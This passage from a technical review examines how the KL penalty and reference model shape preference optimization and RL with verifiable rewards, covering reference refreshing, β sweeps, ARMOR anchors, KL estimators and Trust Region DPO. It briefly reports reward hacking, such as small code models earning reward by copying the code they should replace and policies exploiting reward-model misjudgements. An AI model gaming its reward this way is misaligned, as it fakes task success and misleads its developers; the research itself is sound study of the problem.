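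Fresh samples also help when the first dataset lacked good answers. Ten samples from the reference miss C 35% of the time. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, show that a policy confined to a stored set of answers $S$ falls short of the best objective value by at least $\beta \log(1/\pi^*(S \mid x))$. If the set contains only A and B, the shortfall at β = 0.1 is 0.29, and further passes over the same data can't reduce it. DPO doesn't confine the policy to the stored answers, but the data still contain no information about C.

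### Replacing the reference after every round

Now suppose the developer refreshes the reference, so that each round's result becomes the reference for the next. If every round reaches its optimum, the rewards add up in the exponent:

$$\pi_n(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{n-1}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{n\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

After $n$ rounds at β, the policy is therefore the optimum of one round at β/n. In the example, ten rounds at β = 1, refreshing the reference each time, give C a probability of 0.943, the same as one round at β = 0.1. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) derive this equivalence in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, but in their training runs resetting the reference and lowering β gave different results.

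A developer who monitors only the penalty in each round can miss how far the policy has moved in total. Over those ten rounds, the policy never ends a round more than 0.031 nats (in reverse KL) from that round's reference, but it finishes 1.96 nats from the original model.

*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) presents the same process as steady progress. It proves that each round of iterative DPO with a refreshed reference brings the policy closer to the optimal policy, by at least the KL divergence between the new policy and the old one. This holds in every round only if the optimal policy has the highest possible mean reward. When a single answer has the highest reward, that policy gives it every time, so the guaranteed improvement also concentrates the trained policy on that answer.

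In practice, rounds stop short of their optima. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) bounds the effect for rewards between 0 and 1. It compares the average of the policies from $T$ refreshed rounds with drawing $K$ answers from the initial model and keeping the best one. The averaged policy's mean reward is lower by at most $(\beta/T)\log K$ plus an error term. For $K = 64$ and $\beta = 1$, the first term is 0.42 after ten rounds and 0.04 after a hundred. The error term grows with the average loss left after each round, and running more rounds of the same quality doesn't shrink it.

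Running one round at β/n can be a bad idea, even though it has the same optimum as $n$ rounds at β. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show why in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*. They study REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm that raises the probability of sampled answers in proportion to their reward, and measure how many samples a policy needs on average to produce a best answer. They construct a case with one prompt where the initial model needs at most six. With a fixed reference, a policy can get within a small distance ε of the highest reward only if the penalty is weak. But with a penalty that weak, the number of samples needed grows exponentially in $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ during training, even though the mean reward rises throughout. Training then stalls because the policy almost never produces the best answer, which it needs to learn from.

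Training stalls in this setting because each update pushes an answer in proportion to its own probability, so a common answer that is fairly good gains probability faster than a rare answer that is better. Huang and colleagues used exact gradients, so sampling noise did not cause the stall. A strong penalty would have kept the rare answer available, but it would also have kept the policy near the reference. Refreshing the reference allows a strong penalty in every round and still lets the policy move far from the initial model. For a simplified class of policies, Huang and colleagues prove that refreshed training reaches near-optimal reward with a number of samples and steps that depends on the initial model's chance of giving a best answer. They deliberately constructed the stall as a worst case, and it concerns training on rewards rather than DPO. Still, it is a second way that training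 with a fixed reference can stall well before the optimum.

### Refreshing only part of the reference

Between a fixed reference and a full refresh lies a blend. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse rounds in which both the reference and the sampling mix old and new. They write β for the inverse of the penalty weight, so the formulas below convert it. For a fixed list of answers, let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that people prefer answer $i$ to answer $j$. Round $t$ then uses

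$$\pi_{\text{ref}}^{(t)} \propto \pi_t^{\alpha}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}^{1-\alpha}, \qquad \mu_t = \lambda\, \pi_t + (1-\lambda)\, \pi_0$$

The share α sets how far the reference follows the current policy, from 0 for a fixed reference to 1 for a full refresh. The answers being compared come from a mixture $\mu_t$, with a share λ from the current policy and the rest from a fixed source $\pi_0$, such as an old model or dataset.

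The easiest case to follow is DPO on preferences that fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Chen and colleagues prove that DPO's solution is then the same for every sampling distribution that covers all the answers, and that this is true only for Bradley–Terry preferences. λ therefore drops out, and each round does the following:

$$\log \pi_{t+1}(i) = \alpha \log \pi_t(i) + (1-\alpha)\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(i) + \frac{r(i)}{\beta} + \text{constant}$$

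If the first round uses the original reference, $n$ rounds multiply the reward term by $1 + \alpha + \dots + \alpha^{n-1}$, which tends to $1/(1-\alpha)$ as $n$ grows. Repeating a partial refresh indefinitely is therefore equivalent to one round with $\beta$ replaced by $\beta(1-\alpha)$. The table gives the probability of C in the running example at β = 1.

| Rounds | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 | α = 1 |
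|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.155 | 0.155 | 0.155 | 0.155 |
| 5 | 0.155 | 0.226 | 0.463 | 0.575 |
| 10 | 0.155 | 0.232 | 0.743 | 0.943 |
| 30 | 0.155 | 0.232 | 0.930 | 0.999997 |
| Limit | 0.155 | 0.232 | 0.943 | 1 |

With α = 0.9, the policy heads for the point that a full refresh passes at round ten, and stops there.

### Sampling and cyclic preferences

Chen and colleagues work mainly with IPO, which rewards an answer by its chance of beating an opponent. Here the opponent is an answer drawn from $\mu_t$. The update becomes

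$$\log \pi_{t+1}(i) = \alpha \log \pi_t(i) + (1-\alpha)\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(i) + \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_j P_{ij}\,\mu_t(j) + \text{constant}$$

When λ is above 0, the rewards change whenever the policy does, even if preferences stay the same, so the argument that a fixed reference makes the second round useless no longer applies.

In a simple example, a prompt has two good answers and eight bad ones. People prefer the first good answer to the second 70% of the time, and both beat every bad answer equally often. If opponents are drawn uniformly from all ten answers, the first good answer's chance of winning is only 0.04 higher than the second's, because most opponents are bad answers that both beat equally often. If opponents are drawn only from the good pair, the difference is 0.2. At β = 0.1, and with a reference model that gives both good answers equal probability, one round then makes the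 first answer 7.4 times as likely as the second, compared with 1.5 times when opponents come from all ten. Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this result for cases where a few good answers compete and many poor ones lose to all of them. Better samples therefore shift the policy further towards the best of the good answers, which reduces its variety.

A different problem appears when preferences run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. This can happen if people weigh accuracy in one comparison and brevity in another. Suppose the policy leans towards rock. Its samples then contain a lot of rock, paper wins most comparisons, and the next policy leans towards paper. Its samples favour scissors in turn. For three answers that each beat the next with probability $\tfrac12 + a$, with uniform reference and off-policy sampling, the even split is a resting point, but Chen and colleagues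 prove that the policy oscillates around it without settling if

$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2 \lambda^2}{3\beta^2} > 1$$

With preferences of 80% ($a = 0.3$), fully on-policy sampling and a fixed reference, IPO oscillates when β is below 0.17. With α = 0.9, the threshold rises to 0.40. When the reference is fully refreshed, IPO oscillates at every β as long as some sampling is on-policy. DPO oscillates more readily because, near a 50% preference, the log-odds change four times as fast as the probability. Its threshold with a fixed reference is 0.69, and at its common setting of β = 0.1, an on-policy share of 15% is enough to cause oscillation.

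Chen and colleagues also give a condition under which IPO's rounds converge to a single policy from any starting point, whatever the preferences:

$$\alpha + \frac{\lambda}{2\beta}\,\big\lVert P - \tfrac12 \big\rVert < 1$$

The norm is the largest singular value of the matrix of departures from a 50% preference. For four answers it is at most 1.5. With half the samples on-policy, the condition therefore guarantees convergence for any β above 0.375 with a fixed reference, and for any β above 3.75 with α = 0.9. Many settings that fail the condition also converge. The norm's upper bound grows with the number of possible answers, so for free text the condition supports smaller α, smaller λ and larger β but gives no usable threshold.

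### Concentration, and what remains of the original reference

When preferences are consistent, the rounds settle, but the policy can lose variety. Chen and colleagues assume "strong transitivity": the answers can be ranked, and the preference for a higher answer over a lower one is at least as strong as the preference between any two neighbouring answers in that stretch of the ranking. Bradley–Terry preferences have this property. If the top answer is also strictly preferred to the second, a full refresh drives the policy towards always giving the top answer, under both IPO and DPO. The log-odds in its favour grow at least in proportion to the number of rounds. A tie at the top would prevent this, because the tied answers keep the same odds relative to one another.

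For α below 1, the policy never collapses completely. Its resting point follows from setting $\pi_{t+1} = \pi_t = \pi_\infty$ in the update and dividing by $1-\alpha$:

$$\frac{\pi_\infty(i)}{\pi_\infty(j)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(j)}\, \exp\left(\frac{w(i) - w(j)}{\beta\,(1-\alpha)}\right), \qquad w(i) = \sum_k P_{ik}\,\mu_\infty(k)$$

This is the ratio rule again, with β replaced by $\beta(1-\alpha)$. If people prefer one of two answers 80% of the time, the answers' chances of winning differ by 0.3 whichever opponent they face. With β = 0.1 and a fixed reference, IPO can shift the odds by a factor of 20. With α = 0.5 the factor is about 400, and with α = 0.9 it is about $10^{13}$.

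When α is below 1, each round multiplies the starting policy's influence by α and mixes in the original reference again with weight $1-\alpha$. The reference's contributions add up to exactly 1, so its odds appear at full strength in the resting point, although the preference term has grown. Chen and colleagues remark that a more diverse reference can't fundamentally prevent concentration, and their reason is that repeated rounds geometrically dilute any fixed outside source. The formula doesn't support this for α below 1.

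The difference matters when the reference strongly favours a worse answer. Suppose it gives the worse answer of that pair 10,000 times as often as the better one. At β = 0.1 and α = 0.5, preferences shift the odds towards the better answer by a factor of 400. However many rounds it runs, the policy still settles on giving the worse answer about 25 times as often, so the better answer has a probability of 3.9%. With half the samples on-policy, the paper's collapse theorem for IPO would guarantee the better answer at least 10%, because its bound leaves out the reference's odds, which the DPO version includes. With α = 0.9 the preferences overwhelm the reference, and the remark is right in practice.

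With a full refresh, by contrast, the original reference enters only as the first policy. Its odds remain constant while the preference term grows without limit, so its influence fades. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) describes a similar effect in models that learn from their own judgements. The number of rounds needed to make the initial model's influence negligible grows only with the logarithm of a measure of that model's quality. The fading helps in that setting because the initial model is what holds back improvement.

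The IPO theorem also makes concentration depend on $\lambda/(\beta(1-\alpha))$, which implies that purely off-policy sampling would cause none. But the update rule has no factor of $\lambda$. $\lambda$ affects only the choice of opponent, and has no effect when there are two answers. The extra $\lambda$, which the DPO theorem doesn't have, comes from a step in the proof that doesn't follow from the update.

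### Simulations on HelpSteer scores

Chen and colleagues ran these dynamics on preferences derived from HelpSteer, an Nvidia dataset of 35,331 answers, each scored separately for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They drew 7,497 sets of four answers to the same prompt. For each pair within a set, they picked one of the five attributes at random and used the logistic function to turn the difference in scores into a preference probability. Of the resulting matrices, they kept the 4,924 that were strongly transitive and the 118 that were cyclic. Every run began with a uniform policy and a uniform reference and lasted 3,000 rounds, with λ at 0.5 in the main experiments.

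The results broadly followed the theory. On the cyclic matrices, the average oscillation size under IPO rose with α and with λ/β, though it varied widely between matrices. On the transitive matrices, raising α or lowering β pushed the policy's entropy towards zero. Under DPO, β had more influence than α on both oscillation size and entropy, and α made little difference to the oscillations. The team also took one matrix of each type and replaced its exact probabilities with the results of five simulated labels per pair. The policies behaved in the same ways, but their paths differed a lot between repetitions when the settings were aggressive.

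When the team varied λ separately, more on-policy sampling slightly raised the final entropy on the transitive matrices under both IPO and DPO. This contradicts the collapse theorem's dependence on λ but fits the update rule. A likely reason under IPO is that on-policy opponents are mostly strong. They separate the best answers from one another more sharply, but they can also narrow the gap between the best answer and the worst. With only four answers and no long tail, the second effect can outweigh the first.

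The 118 cyclic matrices don't measure how often people's preferences are cyclic. Scores on any single attribute rank the answers consistently, and the cycles come from judging different pairs on different attributes. Even with this procedure, only 1.6% of the sets were cyclic.

The simulations compute each round's exact optimum for four probabilities from known preferences, without a neural network. This rules out poorly solved rounds, missing answers and changes that spill over from one prompt to another. The text can't break down either, because the four answers are fixed. The simulations run for 3,000 rounds to show where the process ends. A short run would stop well before that: with α = 0.9, three rounds multiply the preference term by 2.7, but the eventual multiple is 10.

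## Experiments that vary the strength of the constraint

In training runs with real language models, lowering β in direct preference optimisation tends to help up to a point and then hurt abruptly. Liu and colleagues measured this in 2024 on two 7-billion-parameter models, one based on Mistral 7B and the other, Tulu 2, on Llama 2. They trained both on UltraFeedback, a set of about 64,000 preference pairs scored by GPT-4, and changed only β. The table gives the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score and the share of held-out pairs in which the policy gave the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one.

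| β | Mistral: score | Mistral: chosen answer more likely | Tulu 2: score | Tulu 2: chosen answer more likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 43.5% | 8.50 | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 49.5% | 9.38 | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 51.3% | 9.96 | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 54.4% | 10.46 | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 7.86 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 70.4% | degenerate text | 68.0% |

Tulu 2 and Zephyr, a DPO model built on the same Mistral starting point, were both trained with β = 0.1. The best values in these experiments were five to ten times smaller, but only slightly above values that harmed the models. Halving β from its best value lowered the Mistral model's score by almost four points and left Tulu 2 worse than before training. The Mistral model's score also dipped at β = 0.05, which suggests that differences of less than a point mean little.

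The choice of β can also determine which method scores higher. ORPO, which uses no reference model, scored 14.7 in a comparable setting, above Zephyr's 13.4 but below the 16.25 that DPO reached at β = 0.01.

At β = 0.1, both policies still gave the rejected answer the higher probability in more than half of the pairs, even though their implicit rewards ranked 72% and 77% of pairs correctly. The starting models favoured the rejected answers, and a tight constraint removed little of that bias. As β fell, the policies ranked more pairs correctly, and this continued even after the quality of their text began to fall. Ranking depends only on the two stored answers, and the DPO loss does not constrain what else the model might write, so the quality of new text can fall while ranking improves.

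### Reward that rises while quality falls

Researchers had seen a similar rise and fall in RLHF. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and then optimised policies against the smaller ones. As a policy moved away from its starting point, its score from the small reward model kept rising, while its score from the large one rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the reverse KL from the initial model, and constants $a$ and $b$ that depend on the reward model, the large model's score followed

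$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

which peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. A KL penalty made no difference to this curve in their setup. It only made the policy stop sooner along it, much as ending training early would.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that win rates for DPO and IPO rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference model grew. The fall often began before the policy had seen the whole training set once. These methods have no separate reward model to exploit, so win rates probably fell because the policy drifted towards answers that no training pair constrains.

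### A decline with a correct reward

The same pattern can appear when the reward is right. *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied it in mathematics, where the reward in both training and testing depends on whether the final answer is correct. The experiments build on GRPO, a common algorithm for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. GRPO samples a group of answers to each problem and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. DAPO is a variant that has no KL penalty and skips problems on which the sampled answers are all right or all wrong.

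The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO until its accuracy on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, peaked at 37% after 140 steps. Beyond that point, the reward on training problems kept rising and AIME24 accuracy fell. They then went back to the peak and resumed training with KL penalties of different strengths, using the peak model as the reference. (A penalty for moving away from the original base model made performance deteriorate rapidly.)

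Without a KL penalty, accuracy fell immediately. With β at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, it improved briefly and then fell. With β at 1, it stayed stable but didn't improve. DeepSeek-R1, a widely copied reasoning model, used 0.001. Huang and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty can't provide both stability and progress, but they tested no values between 0.1 and 1, where a useful setting may lie.

They also measured both directions of KL divergence after 100 steps. Raising β greatly reduced the reverse KL, which the penalty targets, but the forward KL fell much more slowly. The forward KL is large when a policy drops answers that the reference gives, so they take this as a sign that the policy was settling on a few shortcuts and abandoning other sound ways of solving problems.

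That gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because the forward KL also rises when the policy stops giving wrong answers. Suppose the reference solves a problem 37% of the time. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy almost always solves it and keeps the reference's relative probabilities among the correct solutions. Its reverse KL is 0.99 nats and its forward KL is 5.3 nats, although only wrong answers have become rarer. The real runs were not at their optimum, so this example doesn't explain the measured trend, but it shows that a large forward KL alone doesn't establish that good solutions disappeared.

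### Anchors from the reference

Huang and colleagues' remedy, ARMOR, drops the penalty and adds answers from the reference to the training data. For each problem, the reference generates four answers, and ARMOR adds one correct answer to the policy's own samples as an "anchor". The group then always contains a correct solution of a kind the reference produces, even if the policy no longer produces that kind.

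With a reward of 1 or 0, the optimum $\pi^*$ for a very small β is the reference model restricted to its correct answers. The anchors are samples from that distribution, so raising their probability moves the policy towards $\pi^*$, as measured by forward KL.

ARMOR's other component changes the limit on each update. GRPO and DAPO divide a token's probability under the policy being updated by its probability under the policy that generated the sample. Once this ratio leaves a set range, here 0.8 to 1.28, clipping removes the incentive to push it further. Huang and colleagues replace both probabilities with mixtures:

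$$\frac{\alpha\, \pi_\theta + (1-\alpha)\, \pi_{\text{ref}}}{\alpha\, \pi_{\text{old}} + (1-\alpha)\, \pi_{\text{ref}}}$$

Setting the ratio to its upper limit and solving for the policy gives

$$\pi_\theta = 1.28\, \pi_{\text{old}} + 0.28\, \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}$$

The experiments on the Qwen2.5 model used an α of 15/16. Suppose the policy gives a token 1% of the time and the reference gives it 50% of the time. If the token appears in a correct answer, the upper limit on its new probability rises from 1.28% to 2.2%. If it appears in a wrong answer, the lower limit falls from 0.8% to 0.13%. The policy can therefore move fastest on tokens that the reference strongly favours, whether it is recovering useful ones or dropping harmful ones.

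The team applied ARMOR to the best checkpoints of two models. They also tried it on one of them with QAE, a variant that compares answers with a quantile of the group's rewards instead of the average. The table shows mean accuracy in per cent before and after ARMOR, and pass@16 averaged over the three test sets.

| Starting checkpoint | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | 37.1 → 43.0 | 15.2 → 18.1 | 69.4 → 76.1 | 60.5 → 62.3 |
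| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, QAE | 39.8 → 41.6 | 16.0 → 16.2 | 73.5 → 76.6 | 56.8 → 56.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, DAPO | 37.0 → 48.1 | 28.1 → 34.5 | 71.7 → 80.4 | 70.6 → 72.2 |

Huang and colleagues used AIME24 to choose which checkpoints to report, so AIME25 and AMC are fairer tests. The gains with DAPO persist on both. With QAE, the AIME25 score barely changed, and scores on two tests of general knowledge and science fell by one to two points. Pass@16 rose much less than mean accuracy in every case, so most of the improvement came from more reliably solving problems that the model could already solve within 16 attempts.

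Ablations on the Qwen2.5 model suggest that the mixed ratio raises accuracy and the anchors keep training stable. With the mixed ratio but no anchors, AIME24 accuracy peaked above 40% and then declined. Training with anchors and the ordinary ratio was stable but levelled off at a lower accuracy. A fixed, wider clipping range didn't reproduce the benefit of the mixed ratio. ARMOR also improved a checkpoint from step 200, after the decline had begun, though its final accuracy was lower than when training resumed from the peak.

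The anchors may not be the only cause of the stability. ARMOR uses a problem only if at least one of the reference's four answers is correct. A problem that the reference solves 10% of the time passes this filter about a third of the time, so training shifts towards easier problems. No ablation isolates this effect. The extra answers add about 25% to the compute used for sampling. The method also needs a schedule for refreshing the reference, and the team set a different one by hand for each model.

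### Conflicting reports on small penalties

In other settings, a small penalty has been anything from harmful to essential. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to write fast code for Nvidia graphics processors and revise each program over several turns. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) trained one to answer questions about rooms shown in videos, such as which object is closest to a stool. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) had a tiny model find a path between two nodes in a 100-node network.

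| Study | Starting model | Without a penalty | With a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baronio and colleagues | QwQ-32B | Reward kept rising, but longer training produced nonsense | Reward levelled off at β = 0.001; neither 0.001 nor 0.01 prevented the nonsense |
| Liao and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-2B | Training collapsed | β = 0.0001 prevented the collapse |
| Wang and colleagues | One-layer transformer | 100% training accuracy, eventually with one path per pair of points | A larger β kept more paths but lowered training accuracy |

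These studies measured different things. Liao and colleagues plot the collapse of the format reward, which the model earns by putting its reasoning and answer inside the right tags, so their plot doesn't show what happened to accuracy. Baronio and colleagues plot the training reward. In a separate run, in which the model had only one attempt at each program, their reward levelled off after 50 steps even with no penalty (β = 0), so a penalty is only one of several possible causes of a plateau.

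The code-writing model's reasoning had always begun with "Okay," but after about 40 steps it started to open with variants such as "Okay Amigos", an early sign of the breakdown. A strict limit on the size of each update, together with a change in how the loss accounts for answer length, delayed the nonsense until about step 100. A KL penalty constrains the distance from the reference, so it may do little about instability caused by overly large individual updates.

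Wang and colleagues measured variety most cleanly, by counting the different correct paths in 100 samples. Without a penalty, this count kept falling after accuracy reached 100%, and further training then made the model worse on pairs of points it hadn't trained on. They prove that once all wrong steps are gone, a policy-gradient update can't, on average, bring the model closer to choosing evenly among the correct steps. Whichever path is sampled becomes more likely, so chance differences build up even though every path earns the same reward.

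Wang and colleagues attribute the conflicting reports to the quality of the starting model. They show that, under a penalty, the probability of each next step follows the formula for $\pi^*$, with the step's chance of leading to a valid path as the reward. A good step that the starting model rarely takes therefore keeps some probability but can't become very common. A penalty should help when the starting model is already capable and hinder learning when it is weak.

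The code-writing result fits this account. QwQ-32B is a strong model in general, but before training only 11% of its eight-turn attempts at these tasks produced a working program. The visual result fits less well, because Qwen2-VL-2B scored only 23% on the spatial benchmark and still needed a penalty. However, its β was a tenth of the smallest value tried for code, and probably too small to hold back much learning.

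The reliability of the reward also matters, because a penalty is most useful when a policy can raise its score by producing text that the reward model misjudges, as the GPT-2 model did with its gibberish. Automatic checks reduce this danger but don't remove it. In early experiments by Baronio and colleagues, smaller models earned reward by copying the code they were supposed to replace, and the team responded with a stronger model and stricter checks. But the decline in the mathematics experiments occurred even with a correct reward, so an unreliable reward can't be the whole explanation.

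Some of the disagreement may come from differences in when training stopped. In the mathematics experiments, a run with β = 0.1 would have looked like a success if it had ended during the brief improvement, and a failure if it had ended later. Wang and colleagues' unpenalised model would have looked ideal when its training accuracy reached 100% if no one had counted its paths. No one has yet varied the reward, the starting model and the length of training within one experiment, so how much each contributes is unknown.

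### How the penalty is estimated

Even the same β can impose different constraints, depending on how the software estimates the KL divergence. The estimate uses only the tokens that the policy samples. With $\rho = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ for the ratio of the two models' probabilities for a sampled token, the common estimators are

$$K_1 = -\log \rho, \qquad K_3 = \rho - 1 - \log \rho$$

Both estimators equal the reverse KL when averaged over the policy's samples, because the average of ρ is 1. $K_3$ is never negative and usually varies less. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when each is subtracted from the reward or added to the loss. The gradient changes the policy, and it can be wrong even when the estimate of the divergence is accurate.

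The full gradient of the divergence has two parts. One comes from the change in each sample's estimate, and the other from the change in which tokens the policy samples. Software that differentiates the loss automatically captures only the first part, while putting the estimate in the reward captures only the second. For $K_1$ the first part averages to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[\nabla K_1] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[\nabla \log \pi_\theta] = 0$$

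So $K_1$ in the reward gives the correct gradient, and $K_1$ in the loss gives no constraint on average at any β, only noise. For $K_3$ in the loss, which is GRPO's usual choice, the result is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[\nabla K_3] = -\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[\rho\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta] = -\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\nabla \log \pi_\theta]$$

This is the gradient of the forward KL for each token, so GRPO's "reverse KL" penalty is in practice close to a forward KL penalty applied to each token of the policy's own answers. When $K_3$ is in the reward, the same term has the opposite sign, so part of the penalty pushes the policy away from tokens that the reference favours.

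Shah and colleagues tested all four combinations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics, with β from 0.05 to 1.

| Estimator | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| $K_1$ | Correct gradient; stable | No constraint on average; unstable in several runs |
| $K_3$ | Partly pushes away from the reference; partial or complete collapse at every β | Forward KL for each token; stable |

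In both stable combinations, a smaller β gave better results. $K_1$ in the reward also performed better than $K_3$ in the loss. At β = 0.05, its relative advantage for the Qwen model was 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training domain. For the Llama model, the advantage was 16% on mathematics and 4% outside the training domain.

Shah and colleagues attribute the advantage to the correct gradient, but the strength of the constraint may also have differed. Suppose the reference model gives two possible next tokens a probability of 50% each. If the policy has reduced one of them to 40%, both gradients pull it back about equally hard. At 1%, the forward-KL gradient pulls about eleven times as hard as the other. $K_3$ in the loss can therefore be a much tighter constraint at the same β, and looser constraints did better in these experiments. A fairer comparison would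 tune β separately for each estimator.

The difference may also explain how a penalty coefficient of β = 0.0001 could prevent a collapse. Liao and colleagues used the $K_3$ formula, whose gradient weights each sampled token by βρ. If a token is 10,000 times as likely under the reference as under the policy, that weight is 1, about the size of an ordinary reward signal in GRPO. The penalty is negligible on most tokens but strong on the few whose probability under the policy has fallen furthest below the reference.

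Stale samples are another reason to use a small penalty. Large training systems often save time by letting older copies of the policy generate answers while the newest copy trains. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct this way on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. Runs without a penalty became unstable, but β = 0.005 kept training stable, whether the penalty used $K_1$ in the reward or $K_3$ in the loss.

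Huang and colleagues attribute the decline in their mathematics runs to the reverse KL, which they say ignores solutions that the policy has dropped. However, their main experiments used the $K_3$ estimator in the loss, so the penalty's gradient was roughly that of a forward KL. They saw the same pattern when they repeated the sweep with $K_2 = \tfrac12 (\log \rho)^2$, which gives the reverse-KL gradient when used in the loss. The direction of the divergence therefore does not seem to have been decisive.

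A more likely problem is that all these estimators work on the policy's own samples. If the policy now gives a kind of solution once in a thousand attempts, that kind has less than a 2% chance of appearing in a group of 16 answers. When it doesn't appear, no penalty on the sampled tokens can directly restore it. ARMOR's anchors come from the reference model, so they can still include that kind of solution.

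## Experiments that move, replace or remove the reference

The β sweeps kept the reference model fixed throughout each run. Developers can also update it during training, choose a different one from the start, or train without one.

### A reference that follows the policy

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, move the reference while DPO is running. Their method, Trust Region DPO, comes in two versions. The soft update blends the policy's parameters θ into the reference's after every training step, and the hard update copies them over every τ steps:

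$$\text{soft: } \theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{ref}}, \qquad \text{hard: } \theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow \theta \ \text{ every } \tau \text{ steps}$$

The partial refresh in the theoretical analysis mixes the original reference back in every round. The soft update blends with the previous reference, so the original model's share is multiplied by 1 − α at each update and soon becomes negligible.

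A hard update sets every margin back to zero, which restores the full weight of β/2 to every pair. Gorbatovski and colleagues have another reason for it. In practice, DPO often lowers the probability of both answers in a pair and raises that of text that appears in no pair. As margins grow, the loss surface flattens, and they suspect this makes the shift hard to reverse. To test the idea, they took a tiny recurrent network that could produce only nine sequences and trained it on a single preference pair. Over 100 runs, DPO without updates moved some probability onto the seven sequences outside the pair. With either kind of update, those seven lost probability and the chosen sequence gained it.

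They then trained models from the open Pythia family with β = 0.05 on Anthropic's dialogue data and on Reddit summaries. GPT-4 compared 500 answers from each model with those of ordinary DPO. The table gives the percentages of wins and losses; the rest were ties.

| Model | Task | Soft, α = 0.6 | Hard, τ = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8B | Dialogue | 42.4 – 32.4 | 39.8 – 36.8 |
| 2.8B | Summaries | 46.4 – 41.8 | 47.4 – 42.0 |
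| 6.9B | Dialogue | 35.0 – 40.6 | 39.6 – 37.4 |
| 6.9B | Summaries | 40.0 – 47.8 | 49.4 – 41.0 |
| 12B | Dialogue | 40.0 – 36.0 | 39.4 – 34.2 |
| 12B | Summaries | 43.8 – 45.0 | 42.0 – 45.6 |

The moving reference won eight of the twelve comparisons, but most of the differences are small. For the smallest model with soft updates, a sign test that excludes ties gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.006 for dialogue and 0.11 for summaries. The hard-update result on summaries is also odd, because the new reference was used for only the last tenth of training, when the learning rate was already low. One pass over the 73,396 pairs takes about 573 steps at a batch size of 128, so the reference changed only once.

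The gains were much larger on Llama 3 8B. When training started from a model that the team had fine-tuned on chat data, DPO scored 18.2 on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, compared with 27.3 with soft updates and 27.7 with hard ones. IPO scored 14.4, compared with 29.5 and 28.1. These figures somewhat overstate the method's advantage, because the team took the baseline scores from an earlier paper and used values (α = 0.8 and τ = 32) that had worked best for DPO and IPO on AlpacaEval itself. In an independent comparison, *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tuned both methods on a small grid, and Trust Region DPO still beat DPO in all four settings, by 1.4 to 7.5 points.

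Updating the reference too often does damage. With α = 0.9 or τ below 16, training and generation became unstable on Llama 3. In dialogue with the 2.8B model, a hard update every 64 steps lost to ordinary DPO by 51% to 30%. But a soft update with α = 0.1 did about as well as ordinary DPO, at 40% to 38%. In theory, this soft update keeps the reference only about nine steps behind the policy on average, much closer than the hard update does. The soft updates may have run less often than the description implies.

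A moving reference lets the policy move further from the original SFT model at the same β, so comparing methods at equal β would be misleading. Gorbatovski and colleagues therefore varied β and compared answer quality at equal KL divergence from the SFT model. GPT-4 scored answers to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as coherence and helpfulness. The methods scored about the same close to the SFT model. Further away, DPO's scores began to fall, while the moving-reference versions kept improving and reached a higher peak. Lowering β alone would therefore not give DPO the same benefit.

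They also measured Self-BLEU, which scores how much the answers overlap in wording. Lowering β made answers more alike under every method. At the same Self-BLEU, the moving-reference versions gave better answers, so they improved the trade-off between variety and quality but did not remove it. At β = 0.01, the soft version also began to repeat words, an early form of generation collapse.

### Resets in reinforcement learning

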